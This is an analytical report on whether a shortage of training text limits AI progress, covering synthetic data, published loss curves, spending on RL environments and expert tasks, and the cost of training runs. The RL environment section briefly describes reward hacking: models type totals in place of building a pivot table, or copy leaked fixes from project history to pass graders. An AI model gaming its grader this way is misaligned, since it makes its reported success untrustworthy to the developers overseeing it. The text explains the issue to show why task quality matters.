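The best guide for ordinary English prose is the gain of 1.48 to 1.80 measured by Kim and colleagues, who used loss on web text and a well-tuned baseline. If these gains held at full scale, they would cover only five to eight months of growth in demand at the historical rate. Rewriting rejected pages might add somewhat more.

Code and mathematics have much better prospects because developers can use an automatic checker to keep producing correct solutions, as long as they have varied problems and computing power. Law and other well-documented fields fall in between. NVIDIA raised a model's average on a set of legal tests from 65% to 75% with material made largely from court opinions, contracts and regulations, but people had to write those sources first. Translation can give a smaller language more text, but it doesn't add what the language's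 speakers know and have never put into English. Rewriting existing text also can't supply work habits that nobody has written down, such as a claims adjuster's.

No public experiment has fixed the supply of human text at trillions of tokens and then trained a frontier-sized model with and without synthetic additions. Kang and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues went up to 6.2 billion parameters, but trained on only 21 billion tokens. Both studied a single generation of synthetic text, whereas the labs' newest generators were themselves trained on synthetic text.

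## Pretraining progress on record since 2019

If a shortage of text were already holding developers back, each new base model would improve less on the last one, or need far more computing power for the same improvement. Developers rarely publish the figures needed to check this, but in late 2026 outside researchers retraced six years of progress with small models, and OpenAI and Anthropic released the losses of their own base models.

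### Better text and better models

Patel and Han tried to separate how much better text and better models each contributed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (architecture, training algorithm and settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025 they include Ultra-FineWeb, which draws on crawls of the whole web and uses a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipes and collections, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

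These models could not be ranked by loss, because a model has an advantage on held-out text that resembles its own training data. The ranking instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Runs were repeated with different random starting points to reduce noise.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A developer using the 2019 text collection would therefore need 12 times as much compute to match the score from the 2025 collection. The two gains were mostly independent, since the sum of a text effect and a recipe effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. If the efficiency gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

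At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 5.8 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could supply without repeating any text. The gain must therefore have come mainly from choosing and cleaning text better, not from having more of it. The experiment is good evidence that selection matters, but it is poor evidence about a developer who has already used all the text worth selecting.

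Patel and Han doubt that the balance between text and recipes holds for large models, which can make better use of mediocre pages. Much research on models was also meant to make larger training runs possible, rather than to save computing at a fixed size. As models and clusters of chips grow, the adjustments to the parameters can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. Mixtures of experts and FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the main steps in a language model, eased these problems. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, one 50-millionth of Grok 4's estimated training compute, is too small to encounter them, so the experiment captures little of the benefit of such inventions.

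Patel and Han's result leaves a worry about supply. If pretraining has improved because of better collections, and the web is hardly growing, then curation must eventually stop producing gains, and progress would stall unless synthetic text made up the difference. They say they have no positive reason to think this is happening, but their collections stop in 2025 and so miss the most surprising evidence, which comes from 2026.

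### OpenAI's flat years

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. Pachocki released them to support a proposal that labs agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling study, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and explained why he thought loss was a flawed basis for a limit.

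Private text is useful for measuring loss because it is less likely to have been in a model's training data. When GPT-4.5 appeared, Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking AI experiments, noted that web training data often includes public test questions or close variants. A high score may therefore reflect memorization. Nobody outside OpenAI should have been able to train on its private code.

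The table gives the main values, from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The third column is *e* to the power of minus the loss, which is the geometric average probability the model gave to the correct next token. The last column gives the finished models' scores, after all later training, on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses.

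| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Average probability of the correct token | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% | not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 46.8% | not given |

After GPT-4, the curve is nearly flat for a long time. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models, except for GPT-4.5, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone looking at the curve at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had reached a limit.

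OpenAI's reuse of GPT-4o explains much of the flat stretch. If SemiAnalysis is right that the company built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on that base, several of the points are close to repeated measurements of the same pretraining run. The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by only 0.002, which fits this account. The flat curve would then mean that OpenAI wasn't putting a better base into its main products, even though GPT-4.5 shows that it could train a somewhat better one by making the model larger.

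Meanwhile the finished models improved a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the rise in score from 127 for GPT-4o to 149 for o3 to reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived, which coincided with heavier use of RL and more computing spent on each answer. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which was based on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. So a developer in 2024 or 2025 could improve its products more cheaply than by training a new base model, and had this reason to do so even if it had enough text.

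Anthropic's loss record is the best check on whether the flat years reflected a general shortage. It runs from the first Claude to the company's latest internal models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, although their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. But over the whole period before 2026, Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat, according to the evaluation group METR, as summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

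Both companies could draw on much the same public web, so a general shortage of web text would have slowed progress at both. OpenAI's trouble was therefore probably specific to OpenAI. A lab may have better private text than its rivals or make better use of its text, but neither advantage is what people usually mean by a wall in pretraining.

### The break in February 2026

Then OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the series, with a break at February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

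At the later rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it would in more than five years at the earlier rate. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take about five months at the later rate and a little over three years at the earlier one.

The ratio of seven is much less certain than the steepening of the curve. Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Such a fit has a lot of freedom because it has at least four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) and at most 13 data points.

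The slope before the break also averages over two quite different periods. Most of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the loss then hardly fell until GPT-4.5. If we compare only OpenAI's best model at each date, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It then fell by at least 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to the level of 0.76, reached by November 2026. That is nearly a fourfold acceleration, at the bottom of METR's range. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so part of the early improvement in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a level already reached with a larger model.

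Even a fourfold acceleration needs explaining. Under the Chinchilla formula, each time a lab multiplies its compute by the same factor, the reducible part of the loss falls by a smaller amount. A lab whose compute budget grows by a steady factor every year should therefore see its loss fall by less each year.

### What could have caused it

The most ordinary explanation is delay, which *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) criticises METR for leaving out. In this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a new model from about March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. That date is close to METR's break. By then, OpenAI also had more chips than its base models had been using. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so the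 five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left time for further, possibly overlapping runs, each bigger than the last.

gw doesn't present this as certain, only as the account that others have to beat, and it does fit the dates well. It also makes a prediction. If the break was a matter of catching up, the loss should soon return to a gentler slope. From GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, the average fall was a little under 0.06 a year, which would be a reasonable guess at OpenAI's long-run pace with the delay smoothed out. Another year at 0.156 would be hard to explain as a backlog.

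The story of failed runs also doesn't establish why they failed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a run disappointed because of stale text or a fault in the training method. But the public web grows slowly, so OpenAI can't have recovered by waiting for more of it. If text was the problem, the company overcame it with computing power, better methods, or text from other sources.

Larger training runs are part of gw's explanation for the lower losses, and they could account for most of the drop by themselves. Training with more compute lowers the loss even without new ideas, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its training compute grew. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP instead of release dates, which would show whether OpenAI was getting more from each unit of compute or just using more of it.

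The effect of better algorithms is hard to separate from the effect of scale. In Patel and Han's small runs, recipes improved by only about 24% a year, too slowly for such a jump. But they also argue that research on models matters mainly because it makes large runs work at all, and that kind of progress can come suddenly, when a lab fixes whatever was making its big runs fail. Kaplan also credits algorithms, more than larger training runs, with most of the recent growth in capability. Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, so he seems to expect the largest algorithmic gains in the future.

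AI systems may have helped with the research. The best evidence concerns Anthropic and measures capability rather than loss. METR inspected internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. It also reports that AI was probably responsible for much of the gain, though METR had no decisive evidence of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case is. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

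The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), suggests another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration may be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later than at OpenAI. People explained OpenAI's acceleration without crediting coding agents, which were not yet good enough to have caused it.

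This objection weakens the case for AI help at Anthropic, but it can't explain OpenAI's fall in loss, because a base model's loss is measured without RL. For OpenAI, the timing is a better argument against AI help. If a model appeared in March 2026 after three or four months of training, its developers had settled most of the recipe by late 2025. AI help can therefore explain the later drops more easily than the first. It could also matter a great deal for training text in future. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements to training collections are ones an automated researcher could find by training small models on different selections and comparing their scores.

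### How much of the break is measurement

Some of the break could still be an artefact. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this concern about the shape of OpenAI's graph. Mowshowitz doubts it but agrees it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out text.

The tokenizer is one possible source of error. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains about 5% more to predict, so a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before has about 5% higher loss per token. A loss of 0.904 with the new tokenizer would then equal about 0.86 with the old one, and the graph would hide a real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. This kind of error would make the flat years look flatter than they were and the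 break look sharper. It could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched back to shorter tokens around then.

The small size of the test set is probably a lesser problem. Every model is tested on the same passages, so an unusually hard or easy selection shifts all the values together and mostly cancels out when models are compared. It could do more harm if OpenAI's researchers choose between training recipes by their loss on this set, which the company calls its current main evaluation set. Recent models would then look better on it than on other text, even though none of them trained on it.

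Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test made of code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), using 19 open-weight reasoning models of 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of their base models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his main results did not depend on which one he used.

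That is only partly reassuring. Across such a wide range of sizes, a large model will usually beat a small one on every kind of text, so the correlation would be strong whatever each developer's mix of training text. One lab could still have improved much more on code than on prose between one large model and the next.

Anthropic's curve gives some independent evidence that OpenAI's break is real. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, perhaps because it had less of a plateau to recover from. The two companies use different test sets and tokenizers, so they are unlikely to share the same measurement artefact. Measurement errors have therefore probably exaggerated OpenAI's break rather than created it.

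General tests of capability are less supportive. METR expected a break in early 2026 in both the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own index, but found none in either. In a note published on 5 December, three of its researchers offered a hypothesis: models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and OpenAI's models have at some times owed more to this and at others more to a better base, so a jump in one and a slower rise in the other could keep the combined score on a steady trend. This is possible, but buyers have less reason to pay for a better base if the improvement shows up only in the loss.

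Ivanov estimated that open-weight models built on equally good base models still improved by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. This suggests that about half of the progress among these models (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) came without a lower pretraining loss. Most of the rest coincided with better pretraining. It is unknown whether the same split holds at OpenAI or Anthropic.

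### What falling loss implies about text

The strong version of the wall claim, that pretraining has stopped making models better, is now hard to defend. Loss fell at both companies in 2026, and at OpenAI it fell faster than it had in years. The plateau that seemed to support the claim was due in large part to one company reusing the same base model.

Scarce text could still slow progress without stopping it. Loss can keep falling after the supply of text stops growing, because a lab can still enlarge the model or improve the training method. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a fixed stock of text would still allow three to six years of slowing progress. OpenAI's steep curve does not refute this estimate, because neither company separated the effect of text from the effects of computing and algorithms.

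More text alone is very unlikely to explain the fall in loss at OpenAI from 0.90 to 0.76. If each doubling of text lowers the loss by about 6%, as estimated in 2020, that fall would take six to seven times as much fresh text. The estimate comes from much smaller models and a different kind of text, so it is only a rough guide. Still, OpenAI could have found that much new public text within a year only if it had previously left most of it unused. OpenAI more likely combined somewhat more or better text with a much larger run and better methods, in proportions it has not published.

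OpenAI's curve measures prediction of computer code, where a shortage should appear last because developers can generate and check more code. A lab could be short of good new prose, or of text about medicine or in a language with few speakers, and still improve steeply at predicting its own code. Ivanov's correlations make a large gap between OpenAI's results on code and on ordinary web text somewhat less likely, but they don't apply to subjects that few web pages cover.

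The two companies used different text and units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared, not the numbers. Even the shapes depend on which models each company chose to train and release.

To find out whether text limits the largest runs, outsiders would need figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have: each model's training FLOP, distinct tokens, epochs, and loss on several kinds of text. A shortage would show up as rising repetition and a growing gap between the actual loss and the loss the same compute would achieve with fresh text.

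## Spending on reinforcement-learning tasks and expert data

Labs now spend heavily on reinforcement-learning environments and on experts who write tasks. They don't publish how often they repeat their training text, but outsiders can see some of what they buy, and these purchases may show what the labs find hard to get.

### Inside an RL environment

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, newer labs and frontier labs. One training environment they describe is a copy of Excel. The supplier builds a working spreadsheet program, loads it with raw sales records and writes a task, such as making a pivot table that shows revenue by region. The model works in the program much as an office worker would, and the grader then scores its table against a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

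The model attempts each task many times, often 64. In GRPO, a widely used RL method, the training software compares each attempt's score with the average for the group. If two of the 64 attempts pass, the average is 0.03, so each pass is 0.97 above it and each failure 0.03 below. The software then adjusts the model to make the actions in the two successful attempts more likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

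Labs therefore want tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Even at 2%, there is a 27% chance that all 64 attempts fail and the lab has wasted the computation.

This method reinforces whatever the grader accepts. If the grader in the Excel example checks only that the right totals appear in the right cells, the model could add up the sales some other way and type in the totals, and training would then teach it to skip the pivot table. Researchers call this reward hacking. It has come up in practice with software tasks, where the model gets a copy of a project from before its programmers fixed a certain bug, and the grader runs the project's tests. If the supplier forgets to delete the later history, the model can find the programmers' fix, copy it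 and pass, which makes it more likely to look for leaked answers in the next task. Interviewees named resistance to cheating as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations".

A lab can also use the successful attempts for supervised fine-tuning. One founder says labs behind the frontier tend to prefer this because large-scale RL is difficult to run.

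### What one task costs

Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The price of a simple website copy is from SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A supplier's contract with one lab | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

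A lab that wants exclusive use pays roughly four to five times as much.

The simulated software is a small part of the spending. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which at $20,000 each would cost less than $20 million. OpenAI can also reuse the copies for later models, but a task loses its value once the model can reliably solve it. Labs therefore have to keep buying tasks, and much of the price of each one pays for a professional's time. In October 2025 ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that about a fifth of the contractors at the supplier Labelbox earned over $90 an hour. It expected rates for top experts to reach $150 to $250 within 18 months.

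Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, explain why a lab might pay such prices. They assumed that an attempt at a hard task would soon take 500,000 tokens, and valued these at $15 per million, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output. For 64 attempts, that gives

**500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480**

If the lab uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if a bad one wastes $2,400 of computing. The three founded Mechanize, which sells expensive, hand-built tasks. Their calculation probably overstates the computing cost, since the price to customers normally includes a profit margin. They also predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Some months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees still put the usual price at $2,000 or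 less.

### Revenues and forecasts

The blogger willdepue puts total spending on data suppliers at about $7 billion a year, not counting the labs' internal work. He doesn't say how he got this figure, but the suppliers' revenues provide a partial check.

Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals to write and grade tasks, has the best-documented revenue. The Information saw financial documents showing gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. In July its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said revenue was running at $2 billion a year, double the rate of four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. The two figures are compatible given that growth, since $614 million over six months averages about $100 million a month and $2 billion a year is about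 $167 million a month. Mercor pays most of its revenue to its contractors. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same documents.

Figures for its rivals are older or vaguer. *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025) puts Surge's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis estimated that Surge was earning closer to $1 billion a year. Snorkel raised $350 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, 2026). China's *Science and Technology Daily* reported that Snorkel's revenue had grown about 18-fold in a year (Yao, *大模型竞争进入下半场*, 2026), but without a starting figure it is hard to judge the company's size from this.

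Mercor and Surge together account for about $3 billion a year. Willdepue's total would leave $4 billion for Snorkel, Scale AI, Handshake, Turing and dozens of smaller firms, which is possible but unconfirmed.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what it actually spent on experts and RL environments, but some of their plans have been reported. ForkLog, relaying Palazzolo's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* from The Information, put OpenAI's planned spending on both at about $1 billion in 2025. That is about 5% of the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development that year, a figure the Financial Times took from audited accounts (The Energy Mag, *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified*, 2026). Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025. For comparison,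 Epoch AI records that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025.

Sean Cai, speaking in AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), suggested a much higher figure of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per lab on data labelling alone. This is hard to believe, because a single lab would then spend more than willdepue's total for the whole industry and more than half of OpenAI's research budget for 2025.

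Willdepue forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. It would have to nearly double every year from $7 billion in 2026. He reasons that data matters as much as computing, so labs will eventually spend a comparable amount on it. The sum is not absurd next to planned spending on chips. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects its training costs to total nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade, an average of $88 billion a year if it spends the money from 2026 to 2030.

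OpenAI's plans for data are far more modest. Its 2025 plan had spending on experts and environments rising to $8 billion by 2030, and about a dozen buyers would have to spend that much to reach $100 billion. Another internal forecast had the cost of acquiring training data falling from $500 million a year to $200 million, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The two forecasts may cover different things, such as expert labour in one and licences for existing text in the other. Willdepue's forecast is best read as an argument about what labs ought to need. Mercor's revenue is growing fast enough to support it for a year or two, but no lab's known budget supports it for 2030.

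### Many suppliers and few buyers

The trade used to consist mostly of labelling, with large numbers of low-paid workers tagging images or comparing a model's answers. Labs now want records of how skilled people work. Cai distinguishes a finished file from the decisions that led to it, and argues that agents need to learn from the decisions. He also alleges that suppliers routinely sell exercises made up by experts as records of real workflows. He is starting a business that helps companies sell their real records, so he has an interest in the distinction. But buyers do seem to care whether the records are real. The Paris startup OOAK, which sells labs real company records for training agents, says its revenue is running at over $100 million a year (Dina, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*, 2026).

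Snorkel has also switched from selling labelling software to selling finished datasets. Yao describes a project with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in which specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records, then refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting system identified a patient's HER-2 type, which matters for choosing cancer treatments, with 93% accuracy. This saves expert time because a program can apply the rules to any number of records.

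A supplier can lose a large customer quickly. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, but after Meta bought into it, Google and OpenAI took their business elsewhere so that Meta would not learn what data they were ordering. Mercor lost Meta's business after a security breach in March 2026. In the first half of that year, 91% of Mercor's revenue came from makers of foundation models, which contradicts Cai's claim that a very large part of it already comes from other businesses. Mercor has told investors that this share will fall below a third by 2030, as it sells more to companies that train models for their own products. Foody made these customers central to his plans in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which announced $750 million of new funding at a $20 billion valuation.

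Willdepue expects a few suppliers to take over the market. He thinks that as tasks become more specialised, buyers will pay for a reputation for quality, and that the firm with the largest network of experts will find the right expert fastest. He adds that sudden changes in the kind of data labs want have helped established suppliers, who hear about them first. Mercor's purchase of Deeptune, a maker of RL environments, fits this view (Dina, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, 2026). So does a founder's remark to Barber and Denain that the big suppliers' main advantage is that "they have the guys".

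Cai expects each lab to keep using 20 to 30 suppliers, so he thinks the market will stay fragmented. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. It believes Anthropic deliberately encourages this fragmentation, often as a startup's first customer, because competition lowers prices and the startups' investors pay part of the cost. The Information reports that these startups seem to have no lasting protection from competitors, and that a few contracts can take one from nothing to $10 million in annualised revenue fairly quickly. OOAK had raised only $3.7 million when it passed $100 million. Investors valued a would-be Chinese equivalent of Surge at $1 billion on $30 million of orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

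Both could be right about different parts of the market. Large companies have an advantage in recruiting and checking thousands of experts, while a team of ten can build a good copy of one program. But the case for fragmentation is stronger as long as a handful of labs do most of the buying. These labs want many suppliers, worry about sharing a supplier with a rival, and can do the work themselves. OpenAI is building its own team to reduce its dependence on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. Google owns Docs and Sheets and can see how people use them.

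### Spending as evidence of scarcity

Google's annual payment to Reddit would cover only eleven days of Mercor's billings at the June 2026 rate. Such heavy spending on tasks doesn't by itself show that labs have run out of text and have to buy a replacement, because it has at least two explanations. Tasks may be scarce, or they may improve a model more per dollar than text does.

The second explanation fits 2024 and 2025 well. OpenAI raised its models' capability scores sharply through RL while its base model hardly changed, so buying tasks was a good investment however much text remained. Events in 2026 also count against the idea that tasks are a replacement for text. Mercor's revenue doubled in the four months to July, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling much faster than before. If labs had been buying tasks because pretraining had stalled, demand would probably have weakened when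 pretraining recovered.

Erdil and colleagues give another reason spending could rise without a shortage. They treat tasks and computing as complements, so each is worth more when a lab has more of the other. A lab with ten times as many chips would want more and better tasks even if experts were no harder to find. This argument explains the direction of spending better than the amount, because complementarity alone doesn't determine how much a buyer should spend on each.

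Prices would be better evidence of scarcity than total spending, because the price of a task of a given quality would rise if tasks were becoming scarcer. No public data series tracks that price. Hourly rates have risen mostly because labs that once hired students now hire experienced professionals, who always cost more. Mercor's margins don't suggest much of a shortage either, since a supplier that controlled something labs could not get elsewhere would probably keep more than a third of what it charged.

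Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that labs are short of people who can turn professional knowledge into reliable tasks in large numbers. One founder told them that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is. A lab researcher said it was hard to make sure that contractors don't have a language model write the tasks for them. More web text would not relieve this shortage, and the shortage is not evidence that web text is running out.

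### Hard tasks and tasks written by models

Willdepue also claims that labs are "quickly running dry" of hard tasks for RL. The first reasoning models trained on mathematics and programming problems that were already online, and he thinks labs have used up most of the difficult ones. He gives no count, but the claim is plausible because RL tasks can stop being useful as models improve. A web page can help train every new model, but a task that GPT-4o solved 5% of the time may be useless for a model that always solves it. Some tasks that were once impossible become useful as models improve, but only if somebody has written them.

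Developers have to discard much of the material they collect for these tasks, according to SemiAnalysis. SWE-rebench, a public project, began with about 450,000 proposed changes to some 30,000 software projects. A model worked out how to install each project, and the system then ran the project's tests before and after the change. It kept a change only if at least one test failed beforehand, every such test passed afterwards and nothing else broke. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5% of the proposed changes. SemiAnalysis believes buyers are acquiring defunct startups just to get more private code for this process.

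Most other kinds of work have hardly any tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 public benchmarks with 18,797 tasks from a standard list of American occupations and found that the benchmarks covered 924. They covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The map counts tests, not training tasks, and Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps because it sells material to fill them. Still, the map suggests that the shortage is mainly of finished tasks, since there is plenty of work left to base them on.

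Models can already write some of these tasks. In SWE-smith, another public project, a model installs software and plants bugs in it, for example by undoing an old fix or adding a subtle error to a working function. Other bugs come from mechanical edits, such as swapping the two branches of a decision. The system keeps each bug that breaks at least one existing test. Breaking a program is easier than repairing it, so a model can set problems that it cannot yet reliably solve. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each, they would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

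Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would turn away from automatically generated tasks because these are too repetitive and teach too little per dollar of computing. That may be too pessimistic for code, since a lab can combine planted bugs with real ones and discard the easy cases. Other fields are harder because they have no equivalent of a test suite. Some companies have models write rubrics, which are lists of points for a grader to check. SemiAnalysis considers this promising but reported in January 2026 that labs still mostly used rubrics written by people. A model that often misreads financial accounts is likely to put the same mistakes into the rubric, and RL would then reinforce them. For such work, labs will probably keep paying accountants to write the answers, or buying real records that show how each case turned out.

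## What frontier training costs and who pretrains

The prices labs pay for licences and RL tasks are hard to judge without comparing them to the price of computing. The cost of a training run depends on the FLOP in the run, the speed at which a chip does useful work, and the hourly price of a chip.

### The price of one run

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip. At its peak an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but in training it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If it reaches 40% of its peak, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the run takes

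**10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 69 million chip-hours**

At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or $1.40 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the same rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have cost about $13.5 million, and Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million if outside estimates of its size are right.

Olmo 3's pretraining ran a third slower than the assumed speed. It took about 1.16 million H100-hours for roughly 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU. A lab with more engineers may do better, but interruptions and restarts slow every lab down.

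An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a lab that trains in 8-bit roughly halves its bill for the same number of FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size and cost of frontier models from outside, writes in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that 8-bit is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. A FLOP count without the number format therefore leaves the cost uncertain by a factor of two or more.

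The rental price is just as uncertain. Anthropic bought about half of its computing in the third quarter of 2026 under short-term deals, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Owning the chips is probably cheaper than renting them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If it lasts five years, the annual cost is $8.5 billion before interest. A gigawatt would run about 670,000 H100s, so each chip-hour would cost $1.45. But the $38 billion buys newer chips that do roughly twice as much 16-bit work per watt, so the equivalent of an H100-hour costs about 75 cents.

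| Assumptions for 10²⁶ FLOP | Useful operations per second | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4 × 10¹⁴ | $2 | $140 million |
| Speed achieved for Olmo 3 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | $2 | $210 million |
| 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | $2 | $70 million |
| Company-owned data centre with newer chips | 4 × 10¹⁴ (H100 equivalent) | $0.75 | $50 million |

So $140 million is a reasonable middle figure, but it could be wrong by a factor of two or three. The last row also assumes the owner keeps every chip busy for five years, which few will manage.

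The largest developers have far more chips than such a run needs. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million H100s and that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of that supply at the end of 2025. No lab can in practice use two to three million H100s on one job, but if OpenAI could, it would finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 1 to 1.5 days.

### Research costs more than the final run

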